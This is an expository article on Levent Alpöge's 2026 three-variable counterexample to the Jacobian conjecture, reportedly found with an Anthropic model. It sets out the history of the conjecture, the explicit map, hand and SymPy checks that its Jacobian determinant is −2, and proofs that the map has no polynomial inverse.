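# Alpöge's three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

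## Polynomial maps, the Jacobian determinant and the conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture in algebraic geometry concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to turn n numbers into n new numbers. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, computed from its derivatives. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number at every point, the map has a polynomial inverse. The German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the question in 1939, and for 87 years nobody found a proof or a counterexample. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It disproves the conjecture in three dimensions and, by an easy extension, in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open.

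### Polynomial maps and automorphisms

A polynomial is a finite sum of terms, each a number times whole-number powers of the variables. Its degree is the largest total power in any term, so 3x²y − 5x + 1 has degree 3. A polynomial map takes a point with n coordinates to a point with n coordinates, and each output coordinate is a polynomial in the input coordinates. The coordinates here are complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where a and b are real and i² = −1. Cⁿ is the space of all lists of n complex numbers.

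A small example in two variables is

(x, y) ↦ (x + y², y).

The map (x, y) ↦ (x + y², y) shifts each point horizontally by the square of its height and leaves the height unchanged. If the output is (p, q), then y = q and x = p − q², so the inverse is (p, q) ↦ (p − q², q), which is also a polynomial map. A polynomial map with a polynomial inverse is called a polynomial automorphism.

Automorphisms can look a good deal worse than this. Suppose one first applies (x, y) ↦ (x, y + x²), a slide in the vertical direction, and then the sideways slide above. The combined map is

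(x, y) ↦ (x + y² + 2x²y + x⁴, y + x²).

It is not obvious from this formula that the map has an inverse, but undoing the two slides in the opposite order gives the inverse (p, q) ↦ (p − q², q − (p − q²)²). Longer chains of slides produce automorphisms of any degree, with formulas that can fill pages.

Many polynomial maps have no inverse. For example, (x, y) ↦ (x², y) sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input.

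### The Jacobian determinant

The partial derivative of a polynomial with respect to x is its derivative in x with the other variables held fixed. For example, the partial derivatives of x + y² are 1 with respect to x and 2y with respect to y. The Jacobian matrix of a map is the square table of the partial derivatives of its output coordinates, with one row for each coordinate and one column for each variable. The determinant of this matrix is called the Jacobian determinant. For two variables, it is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two.

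The sideways slide has the rows (1, 2y) and (0, 1), so its determinant is 1·1 − 2y·0 = 1. The combined map has the rows (1 + 4xy + 4x³, 2y + 2x²) and (2x, 1). Its determinant is

(1 + 4xy + 4x³) − (2y + 2x²)(2x) = 1,

because every term that contains a variable cancels. For (x², y) the determinant is 2x, which varies from point to point and vanishes along the line x = 0.

The determinant matters because a polynomial map is almost linear near each point. If P is the map, v a point and h a small step, then P(v + h) equals P(v) + J(v)h up to an error of order |h|², where J(v) is the Jacobian matrix at v. A linear map has an inverse exactly when its determinant is nonzero. The inverse function theorem extends this to P near v. If the Jacobian determinant at v is nonzero, then P maps some small region around v one-to-one onto a small region around P(v), and the inverse is differentiable.

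The map (x, y) ↦ (x², y) shows how the determinant relates to local invertibility. Away from the line x = 0, the map has a local inverse, given by a choice of square root. On the line, the determinant is zero and the map folds the plane, sending (ε, y) and (−ε, y) to the same point however small ε is.

A local inverse around every point does not add up to an inverse for the whole map. Consider

(x, y) ↦ (eˣ, y e⁻ˣ),

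which has the rows (eˣ, 0) and (−y e⁻ˣ, e⁻ˣ) and therefore determinant 1 everywhere. Since the exponential function repeats itself after a step of 2πi, the map sends (0, 0) and (2πi, 0) to the same point (1, 0). The exponential is not a polynomial, so this is no threat to the conjecture. It does mean that any proof would have had to use the fact that the formulas are polynomials, since a constant determinant alone is not enough.

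### Why the determinant has to be constant

The determinant of a polynomial map is itself a polynomial, because it is a sum of products of derivatives of polynomials. If the map is a polynomial automorphism, then this polynomial is a nonzero constant. The reason is the chain rule, by which the Jacobian matrix of a composite map is the product of the two Jacobian matrices. Let P be the automorphism and Q its inverse. Doing P and then Q returns every point to where it started, and the map that leaves every point in place has determinant 1. Hence

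det J_Q(P(v)) · det J_P(v) = 1 for every v.

Both factors are polynomials in the coordinates of v. Multiplying two nonzero polynomials adds their degrees, and 1 has degree 0, so both factors have degree 0.

The determinant must also be constant if it is never zero, even without assuming that the map has an inverse. This is because a polynomial over the complex numbers that never takes the value zero is constant. In one variable, by the fundamental theorem of algebra, every nonconstant polynomial has a root. In several variables, a nonconstant polynomial g takes different values at some two points v and w. Restricting g to the line through them gives g(v + λ(w − v)), a polynomial in the single variable λ. It has different values at λ = 0 and λ = 1, so it is not constant and has a root, which means g is zero somewhere on the line.

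This fact allows the conjecture's hypothesis to be stated without mentioning constants. Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a polynomial map of Cⁿ has a nonzero constant determinant exactly when it is invertible near every point. One direction follows from the inverse function theorem and the argument just given. The other, that a polynomial map with a local inverse everywhere has a determinant that is never zero, requires a less elementary theorem of complex analysis.

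The argument breaks down over the real numbers. The polynomial 1 + x² is never zero at a real point and is not constant.

### The conjecture

A Keller map is a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Every polynomial automorphism is a Keller map, by the chain rule. The Jacobian conjecture is the converse:

Every Keller map from Cⁿ to Cⁿ is a polynomial automorphism.

With one variable, the determinant is the derivative. If it is a nonzero constant k, the map is x ↦ kx + m for some number m, and its inverse is p ↦ (p − m)/k. So the conjecture is true for n = 1.

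The conjecture is nontrivial in two or more variables, where a Keller map need not be linear, as the slides above show. Tao reads the conjecture as the claim that local invertibility implies global invertibility. The exponential example shows that this is false for differentiable maps in general, but mathematicians hoped that polynomials were rigid enough for it to hold.

A Keller map that sends two different points to the same point is enough to refute the conjecture in its dimension. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, recalls a theorem of Białynicki-Birula and Rosenlicht that if a polynomial map of Cⁿ never merges two points, then it reaches every point and its inverse is polynomial. Every counterexample must therefore merge points somewhere. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, explains in Monash Lens' *‘hello there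 the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* that it is easy to write down a polynomial map that merges points, and easy to write down one with constant determinant, but hard to get both at once.

### Kraus, Keller and the failed proofs

In 1884, before Keller, the Czech mathematician Ludwig Kraus published a paper whose main result was the two-variable conjecture together with its converse. Kraus believed he had proved it. Rodríguez Díaz (2025), in *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture*, found the paper by searching a database of mathematical literature for *Functionaldeterminanten*, the old German term for the determinant.

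Kraus fixed the first output coordinate and treated x as a function of the second. One value of that output may correspond to several values of x, so this function is many-valued. He wanted to show that it has no branch points, where some of its values merge and change places. A function of this kind without branch points is single-valued, and the map is then invertible. His argument works where the values of x stay finite, because the nonzero determinant and the inverse function theorem rule out branching there.

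But x can also go to infinity while the output approaches a finite number. Kraus treated this case the same way, using a coordinate w that is zero at infinity, which required the derivative of x at w = 0. Near that point x grows like 1/wᵐ for some positive whole number m, so the derivative does not exist and the step fails. Rodríguez Díaz notes that controlling behavior at infinity has remained the main obstacle for geometric approaches ever since. Alpöge's map is invertible near every point and fails to be one-to-one only because, in Gao's description, preimages can escape to infinity.

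Keller raised the question in a 1939 paper. He also settled the case in which the map has an inverse whose formulas may be quotients of polynomials. For a Keller map, such an inverse is always polynomial. According to Gao, the problem became widely known through a 1982 survey by Bass, Connell and Wright and a later book by Arno van den Essen. The survey also reduces the problem to maps of degree 3, though the reduction adds variables. Stephen Smale, a Fields medalist, included the conjecture in his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century.

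Many people thought they had a proof. Lee names the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner among those whose arguments contained subtle errors, and MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture* counts at least five incorrect published proofs. However, Edward Formanek, Tzuong-Tsieng Moh and van den Essen all suggested, in papers published between 1997 and 2011, that the conjecture might be true for two variables and false for more.

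Among the results that did hold up, the cleanest is a theorem that Stuart Wang published in 1980: the conjecture is true in every dimension for maps of degree at most 2. There is a short way to see it. For a map P of degree at most 2, the linear approximation becomes exact if one takes the derivatives at the midpoint, so that

P(v) − P(w) = J((v + w)/2) · (v − w)

for any two points v and w. (Expand P around the midpoint: the second-order terms are the same at both ends and drop out of the difference.) Suppose P sends v and w to the same point and v ≠ w. Then the matrix at the midpoint turns the nonzero vector v − w into zero, so its determinant is zero, and P is not a Keller map. A Keller map of degree at most 2 therefore never merges two points, and by the theorem of Białynicki-Birula and Rosenlicht it has a polynomial inverse. For degree 3 the expansion leaves a third-order term that does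 not cancel, and the argument stops there.

### Pinchuk's map of the real plane

A real polynomial can be nonzero at every real point without being constant, so over the real numbers one can ask the stronger question of whether a polynomial map must be one-to-one whenever its Jacobian determinant is never zero. In 1994 Sergey Pinchuk showed that it need not be, by constructing a polynomial map of the real plane, with components of degree 10 and 25, that has a nowhere-zero determinant but is not one-to-one.

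Pinchuk's example did not disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Its determinant is a nonconstant polynomial, so it has zeros at complex points, and the example is not a Keller map of C². Gao still calls it "an early warning." Like the exponential map on the complex plane, Pinchuk's map on the real plane is invertible near every point but sends some points that are far apart to the same point. After 1994, anyone who believed the conjecture had to believe that working over the complex numbers, or requiring a constant determinant, ruled out such examples.

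### The announcement

Alpöge published the counterexample as a post on the social media platform X. It consists of a greeting, a formula and two facts about the formula. With names for the three output coordinates, the map is F = (f1, f2, f3), where

f1 = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f2 = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f3 = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The rest of the post claims that F has Jacobian determinant −2 and sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). One of these points is (0, 0, −1/4). The other two are (1, −3/2, 13/2) and the point obtained from it by reversing the signs of x and y, (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The post does not include a derivation or describe how the search went. A member of a mailing list copied the post into *On disproving and resurrecting the Jacobian conjecture (1939)*, a thread that van Tol (2026) started.

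In the greeting, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Alpöge thanks "my close friend akhil" for raising the question and "my other close friend fable" for work done during the World Cup final. Akhil is Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago. Fable is Claude Fable 5, a large language model that Anthropic had released on 9 June.

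Sources date the announcement differently because of time zones. Gao gives 19 July 2026, while Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, give 20 July. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, recalls hearing on 20 July of a map that Alpöge had found a few hours earlier, but his bibliography dates the announcement to the 19th. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, gives the time of the post as 2:19 UTC, which was 20 July in Europe and 10:19 in the evening of 19 July in New York. X encodes the creation time in each post's identification number, and this one decodes to 02:19:17 UTC on 20 July, which confirms Woit's time.

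The counterexample was confirmed within hours. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that by the time he woke up the next morning, somebody had checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). On 21 July, Ramos and colleagues gave a separate proof in Isabelle, a similar system, covering the determinant, the three points with the same image and the lack of a polynomial inverse.

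## The formula and why its Jacobian determinant is −2

A computer can confirm the determinant in a fraction of a second, which is why the checks came so quickly. There is also a proof that fits on a sheet of paper. Expanding the Jacobian determinant of F directly gives a sum of 204 products, one of which is −2, and the other 203 cancel. A symmetry in the formula makes most of that work unnecessary.

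### The three components

Alpöge posted the map in partly factored form. Multiplying out the brackets gives

f1 = z + 4y² + 3xyz + 7xy³ + 3x²y²z + 3x²y⁴ + x³y³z

f2 = y + 3xz + 12xy² + 6x²yz + 9x²y³ + 3x³y²z

f3 = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The three components have sixteen terms in total, with whole-number coefficients no larger than 12. Their highest-degree terms are x³y³z, 3x³y²z and −x³z, so the components have degrees 7, 6 and 4, as Gao also states. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (Pissolato, 2026) gives the third degree as 5, but this is a misprint, since the same passage lists −x³z as the highest-degree term.

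The variable z never appears to a power higher than the first, so if x and y stay fixed and z varies, the output moves along a straight line. The output cannot stay constant as z varies, because the determinant is not zero.

Four abbreviations shorten everything that follows:

s = xy, t = x²z, u = 1 + xy, γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z.

In terms of s and t, u is 1 + s and γ is 2 − 3s − t. The map becomes

f1 = u³z + y²u(4 + 3s)

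f2 = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3s)

f3 = xγ.

For example, the map sends the origin to itself and (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 2). At (1, 1, 1) we have s = 1 and u = 2, so f1 = 8 + 14 = 22, f2 = 1 + 12 + 21 = 34 and f3 = 2 − 3 − 1 = −2.

On the plane x = 0 nearly all the terms drop out, and

F(0, y, z) = (z + 4y², y, 0).

This is a slide of the kind that makes up the simplest automorphisms. Shaska (2026) points out in *Graded Keller maps and the Jacobian Conjecture* that it maps the plane x = 0 one-to-one onto the plane of targets whose third coordinate is zero, with (a, b, 0) coming from (0, b, a − 4b²). Two points in the plane x = 0 therefore never share an image under F, and of the three points in Alpöge's post that do share one, only (0, 0, −1/4) lies in this plane.

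### The scaling symmetry

Pick any nonzero number λ and replace (x, y, z) by (λx, y/λ, z/λ²). The products xy and x²z do not change, so s, t, u and γ keep their values. What does change is the loose factor in front of each piece. In f1 these factors are z and y², and both pick up λ⁻². In f2 they are y, xz and xy², which all pick up λ⁻¹, and f3 = xγ picks up λ. Hence

F(λx, y/λ, z/λ²) = (λ⁻² f1, λ⁻¹ f2, λ f3),

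where f1, f2 and f3 on the right are the values at the original point.

For example, F sends (1, 1, 1) to (22, 34, −2). With λ = 2, it must then send (2, 1/2, 1/4) to (22/4, 34/2, −4) = (11/2, 17, −4), and direct substitution confirms this.

The symmetry also appears in the individual terms. Let x have weight 1, y weight −1 and z weight −2, and let the weight of a term be the sum of the weights of its factors. Then every term has weight −2 in f1, −1 in f2 and 1 in f3. In f1, for example, x³y³z has weight 3 − 3 − 2 = −2, and x²y⁴ has weight 2 − 4 = −2. Shaska notes that these are the only possible weights, up to a common factor. The terms x, x²y and x³z of f3 have equal weights only if the weight of y is −1 times that of x and the weight of z is −2 times that of x.

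The mixed signs of the weights matter because Shaska proves that a Keller map with a scaling symmetry is always an automorphism if all the weights are positive. To see why such a map must be one-to-one, suppose it sends two points to the same image. Scaling both points by any nonzero λ gives two points that also share an image. As λ shrinks to zero, positive weights bring both scaled points towards the origin. The map is one-to-one near the origin by the inverse function theorem, so the scaled points are equal for small λ, and so are the original points. The argument fails for F because λx shrinks with λ but y/λ and z/λ² grow, so any point with a nonzero y or z goes to infinity.

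### From three variables to two

The symmetry has a strong consequence for the determinant. Under the scaling, the entries in the three rows of the Jacobian matrix pick up factors λ⁻², λ⁻¹ and λ from f1, f2 and f3. The columns contribute factors too, since a derivative with respect to x divides by the factor λ that x carries, and similarly for y and z. These column factors are λ⁻¹, λ and λ². Each product in the determinant takes one entry from every row and one from every column, so its total factor is

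λ⁻²·λ⁻¹·λ · λ⁻¹·λ·λ² = λ⁻²·λ² = 1.

The determinant is therefore a polynomial in x, y and z that the scaling leaves alone. Scaling multiplies a term xⁱyʲzᵏ by λ to the power i − j − 2k, so only terms with i = j + 2k can occur. Such a term is

x^(j+2k) yʲ zᵏ = (xy)ʲ(x²z)ᵏ = sʲtᵏ.

So the determinant is a polynomial in s and t alone. Call it D(s, t).

Its constant term is its value at the origin, where only the first-degree parts of the components, z, y and 2x, matter. The Jacobian matrix there has rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so its determinant is −2. Shaska uses this as a shortcut, since anyone who already knows that the determinant is constant can read off its value from these three coefficients. It remains to show that D has no other terms.

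Since D depends only on s and t, it is enough to compute it at points with x = 1. There y = s and z = t, so every pair (s, t) occurs. Define

A = x² f1 = u³t + s²u(4 + 3s)

B = x f2 = s + 3u²t + 3s²(4 + 3s).

Like γ, A and B are polynomials in s and t. When x is not zero, f1 = A/x², f2 = B/x and f3 = xγ. A_s and A_t denote the partial derivatives of A with respect to s and t, and B_s and B_t denote those of B.

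At x = 1, the derivatives of f1 with respect to y and z are simply A_s and A_t. The derivative with respect to x has three parts, because x appears in the factor 1/x², in s = xy and in t = x²z. It comes to −2A + sA_s + 2tA_t. Treating f2 and f3 in the same way gives a Jacobian matrix with rows

(−2A + sA_s + 2tA_t, A_s, A_t)

(−B + sB_s + 2tB_t, B_s, B_t)

(γ − 3s − 2t, −3, −1).

A determinant stays the same when one subtracts a multiple of one column from another. Subtracting s times the second column and 2t times the third from the first leaves

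(−2A, A_s, A_t)

(−B, B_s, B_t)

(γ, −3, −1).

### The calculation by hand

Expanding this three-by-three determinant and collecting the terms that contain A, B and γ as factors from the first column gives

D = 2A(B_s − 3B_t) + B(3A_t − A_s) + γ(A_sB_t − A_tB_s).

The ingredients, multiplied out in s but with powers of u left standing, are

A = u³t + 4s² + 7s³ + 3s⁴

B = 3u²t + s + 12s² + 9s³

A_s = 3u²t + 8s + 21s² + 12s³, A_t = u³

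B_s = 6ut + 1 + 24s + 27s², B_t = 3u².

From these the three brackets follow:

B_s − 3B_t = 6ut + 18s² + 6s − 8

3A_t − A_s = −3u²t − 9s³ − 12s² + s + 3

A_sB_t − A_tB_s = u²(3u²t + 9s³ + 12s² − s − 1).

A, B, γ and the brackets are each at most linear in t, so D has a t² part, a t part and a part without t.

The coefficient of t² comes from multiplying the t terms in each product. The first product gives 2·u³·6u = 12u⁴, the second gives 3u²·(−3u²) = −9u⁴, and the third gives −1·3u⁴ = −3u⁴, so the coefficient is zero.

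For the first power of t, each product contributes in two ways, with the t coming from either factor. All three contributions turn out to be multiples of u². The first product, for instance, gives

2[u³(18s² + 6s − 8) + 6u·s²u(4 + 3s)] = u²(72s³ + 96s² − 4s − 16).

The second gives

3u²(−9s³ − 12s² + s + 3) − 3u²(s + 12s² + 9s³) = u²(−54s³ − 72s² + 9),

and the third, in which γ supplies 2 − 3s and −t, gives

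u²[3u²(2 − 3s) − (9s³ + 12s² − s − 1)] = u²(−18s³ − 24s² + 4s + 7).

When we add the brackets, the s³ coefficients sum to 72 − 54 − 18 = 0, the s² coefficients to 96 − 72 − 24 = 0, the s coefficients to −4 + 4 = 0, and the constants to −16 + 9 + 7 = 0. The t part also vanishes.

The part without t is a polynomial in s of degree at most 6. It is the sum of

2(4s² + 7s³ + 3s⁴)(18s² + 6s − 8),

(s + 12s² + 9s³)(−9s³ − 12s² + s + 3) and

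(2 − 3s)u²(9s³ + 12s² − s − 1).

Their coefficients are as follows.

| Part of D without t | s⁶ | s⁵ | s⁴ | s³ | s² | s | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 2A(B_s − 3B_t) | 108 | 288 | 180 | −64 | −64 | 0 | 0 |
| from B(3A_t − A_s) | −81 | −216 | −144 | 27 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| from γ(A_sB_t − A_tB_s) | −27 | −72 | −36 | 37 | 27 | −3 | −2 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

So D = −2.

The proof covers the plane x = 0, even though the formulas f1 = A/x² and f2 = B/x are undefined there. By the symmetry argument, the determinant equals D(s, t) as a polynomial in x, y and z, with no division. The proof uses the points with x = 1 only to find that D is −2, so the determinant is −2 at every point, including those with x = 0. This is also easy to check directly. On the plane x = 0, the Jacobian matrix has rows (3yz + 7y³, 8y, 1), (3z + 12y², 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and expanding along the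 last row gives 2(8y·0 − 1·1) = −2.

The conjecture requires only that the determinant be a nonzero constant, so the value −2 is not important. Ramos and colleagues multiply f1 by −1/2 to get a counterexample with determinant 1. For real inputs, a determinant of −2 means that F doubles volumes near every point, and the minus sign means that it also turns shapes into their mirror images.

The version in van den Essen is F with its input and output coordinates rescaled, and it has determinant −1/9. The input rescaling has determinant 16/3 and the output rescaling has determinant 1/96, so the determinant is −2 · 16/3 · 1/96 = −1/9. He also splits the determinant by powers, in his case powers of z, and uses the vanishing of each part to find the map.

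### A shorter calculation in u and γ

Large coefficients such as 288 and −216 cancel in the table, which suggests that s and t are not the best variables. Using u and γ instead, with s = u − 1 and t = 5 − 3u − γ, most of the terms disappear before the determinant even comes in. The polynomials A and B become

A = u + u² − γu³

B = 2 + 4u − 3γu².

Both expressions appear in Gao as factors in a description of F by tangent lines. By comparison, the versions in s and t have seven and six terms when fully expanded.

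Changing variables affects the last two columns of the matrix. By the chain rule A_s = A_u − 3A_γ and A_t = −A_γ, where A_u and A_γ are now derivatives with respect to u and γ. Subtracting three times the third column from the second turns A_s into A_u, and taking the minus sign out of the third column changes the sign of the whole determinant. So D is minus the determinant of the matrix with rows

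(−2A, 1 + 2u − 3γu², −u³)

(−B, 4 − 6γu, −3u²)

(γ, 0, 1).

The zero in the last row makes the expansion short. There are three pieces:

γ[−3u²(1 + 2u − 3γu²) + u³(4 − 6γu)] = −3γu² − 2γu³ + 3γ²u⁴

−2A(4 − 6γu) = −8u − 8u² + 12γu² + 20γu³ − 12γ²u⁴

B(1 + 2u − 3γu²) = 2 + 8u + 8u² − 9γu² − 18γu³ + 9γ²u⁴.

The terms in u, u², γu², γu³ and γ²u⁴ each cancel, leaving only the 2, so D = −2 again.

### How many coincidences does the formula need?

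Five is far below the number that a first look at the formula suggests. Tao says the map, in the form Alpöge posted, seems like "a massive miracle," and he counts the conditions it must satisfy. F has degree 7, so its partial derivatives have degree at most 6, and the determinant, a sum of products of three of them, could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has (21·20·19)/(3·2·1) = 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant term must vanish, which gives 1,329 conditions. (A stored copy of Tao's post misprints this number as 1,299.) A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has only 120 coefficients to choose. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

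A map has three components, so it is fairer to compare with 360 coefficients. The components actually have degrees 7, 6 and 4, which lowers the number of conditions as well as the number of coefficients. Their derivatives have degrees at most 6, 5 and 3, so the determinant has degree at most 14. This gives 679 conditions on 120 + 84 + 35 = 239 coefficients, which is still almost three conditions for every free coefficient.

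The scaling symmetry changes the picture. Suppose that one looks only for maps with the same symmetry as F, with z appearing only to the first power and with A, B and γ of the same degrees in s and t as before, namely 4, 3 and 1. The determinant is then a polynomial in s and t of total degree at most 4 + 3 + 1 − 2 = 6, and t occurs in it at most squared. Its possible terms are

1, s, …, s⁶ (seven terms)

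t, st, …, s⁵t (six terms)

t², st², …, s⁴t² (five terms).

One of these eighteen coefficients is the constant term, which can have any nonzero value, and the other seventeen must be zero. The rest of Tao's 1,329 conditions hold automatically.

There are also fewer free coefficients. A can contain s², s³, s⁴, t, st, s²t and s³t, which gives it seven coefficients. It cannot contain 1 or s, because f1 = A/x² has to be a polynomial, and s/x² is y/x. By the same reasoning, B has six coefficients, since it cannot have a constant term, and γ has three. That makes sixteen coefficients for seventeen conditions. Three of the sixteen only scale the determinant, because multiplying A, B or γ by a number multiplies the determinant by the same number.

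So the system still has a few more conditions than unknowns, and it remains somewhat surprising that a solution exists. Shaska finds something similar for a slightly larger family, in which t may appear to higher powers. He counts 27 equations on a space of 22 dimensions, and a typical system of that size would have no solution.

The smaller system is much more tractable because every term in the expression for D contains one factor from A, one from B and one from γ, or their derivatives. Each of the seventeen equations is therefore linear in the coefficients of any one of these polynomials once the other two are fixed. Shaska points out that one can then search by choosing two of the polynomials and solving linear equations for the third. This is very different from the blind search that Tao's count rules out, although the count alone does not explain why the equations have a solution. Tao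 gives a more conceptual reason, which starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one.

### Checking it by computer

John D. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* describes the determinant check as a "tedious but simple calculus exercise," and a computer algebra system removes the tedium. The following lines use SymPy, a free Python library for exact algebra with symbols:

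```python
from sympy import symbols, Matrix, expand

x, y, z = symbols('x y z')
s, t = x*y, x**2*z
u, gamma = 1 + s, 2 - 3*s - t
F = Matrix([
    u**3*z + y**2*u*(4 + 3*s),
    y + 3*x*(u**2*z + y**2*(4 + 3*s)),
    x*gamma,
])

print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))   # -2
print(F.subs({x: 1, y: 1, z: 1}))            # 22, 34, -2
```

The command `expand` multiplies everything out and collects like terms. Without it, the program prints a long, unsimplified expression equal to −2. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* has an equivalent three-line check in Mathematica, which also compares the images of two of Alpöge's points.

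Readers who rely on programs like these have to trust the algebra software. The Isabelle proof by Ramos and colleagues requires less trust because it writes out all nine partial derivatives as explicit polynomials, and Isabelle verifies that they are the derivatives of f1, f2 and f3 in the sense of calculus.

The determinant can also be proved to be −2 by arithmetic alone. At x = 1 it is a polynomial in y and z, of degree at most 6 in y and at most 2 in z, so its values at every combination of seven integer values of y and three of z determine it completely. If all 21 values are −2, the determinant is −2 for every y and z, and the scaling symmetry extends the result to all other points. Each value is the determinant of a matrix of integers. At (1, −1, 0), for instance, the rows are (−1, 1, 0), (−6, 4, 0) and (8, −3, −1), and the determinant is −1·(−4 + 6) = −2.

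## Why the map has no inverse

The Jacobian determinant of F is −2 everywhere, so F is a Keller map, and the Jacobian conjecture implies that it has a polynomial inverse. Two different points with the same image are enough to refute this, and Alpöge's post gives three such points.

### Three points with one image

At (0, 0, −1/4) both x and y are zero, so every term of the map vanishes except the z in f1. The image is (−1/4, 0, 0).

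At (1, −3/2, 13/2) we have s = xy = −3/2 and t = x²z = 13/2. Therefore u = −1/2, 4 + 3s = −1/2 and γ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The three components are

f1 = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f2 = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f3 = 1 · 0 = 0.

The third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), differs from the second only in the signs of x and y. Changing both signs doesn't affect s, t, u or γ, so it doesn't affect f1, whose only other factors are z and y². Every term in f2 and f3 changes sign, but both are zero at the second point, so the image is again (−1/4, 0, 0).

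An inverse G would have to satisfy G(F(v)) = v for every point v. Then G(−1/4, 0, 0) would have to equal all three points that F sends to (−1/4, 0, 0), which no function can do. This argument holds whatever the formula for G, so it also rules out inverses that use square roots or exponentials, and even discontinuous ones. The three points have rational coordinates, so the map has no inverse on real or rational space either.

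The scaling symmetry explains the plus-or-minus pair. With λ = −1 it becomes

F(−x, −y, z) = (f1, −f2, −f3),

so a half-turn about the z-axis in the input space produces a half-turn about the first axis in the output space. The output half-turn leaves every target (a, 0, 0) in place. If a point off the z-axis lands on such a target, its partner under the input half-turn therefore lands there too. The third point comes just as cheaply, because F(0, 0, z) = (z, 0, 0) for every z. To find the whole collision, one only has to solve f2 = 0 and f3 = 0 at a point with x ≠ 0.

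### Every preimage of (a, 0, 0)

Solving those two equations completely gives the fibre over (a, 0, 0), the set of all points that F sends there. Since f3 = xγ = 0 on this fibre, either x = 0 or γ = 0.

If x = 0, then F(0, y, z) = (z + 4y², y, 0). This equals (a, 0, 0) only when y = 0 and z = a, so the only solution with x = 0 is (0, 0, a).

If x ≠ 0, then γ = 0, and the short formulas for x²f1 and xf2 in terms of u and γ reduce to

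x²f1 = u + u² and xf2 = 2 + 4u.

The condition f2 = 0 gives u = −1/2, so xy = −3/2. From γ = 0 we get x²z = 2 − 3xy = 13/2. Finally x²f1 = −1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4, and f1 = a gives

x² = −1/(4a).

For a ≠ 0 this equation has two solutions, x and −x. Each determines y = −3/(2x) and z = 13/(2x²) = −26a. These two points bring the total in the fibre to exactly three. The numbers −3/2 and 13/2 in Alpöge's post are the only possible values of xy and x²z at these two points, and setting a = −1/4 gives x = ±1.

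| a | Preimage with x = 0 | Other preimages of (a, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 0, −1) | (1/2, −3, 26) and (−1/2, 3, 26) |
| −1/16 | (0, 0, −1/16) | (2, −3/4, 13/8) and (−2, 3/4, 13/8) |
| −1/400 | (0, 0, −1/400) | (10, −3/20, 13/200) and (−10, 3/20, 13/200) |
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | none |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (i/2, 3i, −26) and (−i/2, −3i, −26) |

For positive a, the two values of x are imaginary, and (0, 0, a) is the only real preimage. For a = 0, the equation for x² has no solution, so the origin is the only point that F sends to the origin.

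The rows for −1/16, −1/400 and 0 show how two of the three preimages disappear. As a tends to 0, y and z tend to 0 while x grows without bound. The two points run off to infinity in opposite directions, closer and closer to the x-axis. The scaling symmetry gives the same picture in one line, since applying it to (1, −3/2, 13/2) yields

F(λ, −3/(2λ), 13/(2λ²)) = (−1/(4λ²), 0, 0).

The input goes to infinity with λ, and the output goes to the origin.

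### A proof without any points

There is a second proof that F has no polynomial inverse, and one can read it off the third component. A polynomial is irreducible if it is not a product of two nonconstant polynomials. Every component of a polynomial automorphism is irreducible, but

f3 = x(2 − 3xy − x²z).

Van den Essen credits the observation to his former student Stefan Maubach, who made it on the phone after van den Essen sent him the map. Algebraists call a component of an automorphism a coordinate. Maubach called f3 a "fake coordinate", meaning a component of a Keller map that is not a component of any automorphism.

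To see why a factorization rules out an inverse, suppose that F had a polynomial inverse with components G1, G2 and G3. Applying the inverse and then F must return every target (a, b, c) to itself. In the third coordinate, this means

G1 · (2 − 3G1G2 − G1²G3) = c.

The right side has degree 1, and degrees add when polynomials multiply, so one of the two factors on the left is constant. Substituting f1, f2 and f3 for a, b and c turns the first factor into x and the second into 2 − 3xy − x²z, because the inverse undoes F. Neither is constant, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning works for any component of any automorphism.

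The first component also shows that the map has no inverse, because 1 + xy divides both of its terms. The second component does not factor. It has the form pz + q, where p = 3x(1 + xy)² and q = y(1 + 12xy + 9x²y²), so any factor free of z would have to divide both p and q, which have no common factor. A Keller map can lack an inverse even if all its components are irreducible. One example is (f1 + f2, f2, f2 + f3), which has determinant −2, sends the same three points to (−1/4, 0, 0), and has no component that factors.

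Because f3 factors, the points with f3 = 0 form two surfaces, the plane x = 0 and the surface γ = 0. These never meet, since γ = 2 wherever x = 0. In general, two factors g and h of one component of a Keller map can never both be zero at the same point. If they were, every first derivative of gh would be zero there, so the Jacobian matrix would have a row of zeros and its determinant would be zero, which is impossible for a Keller map.

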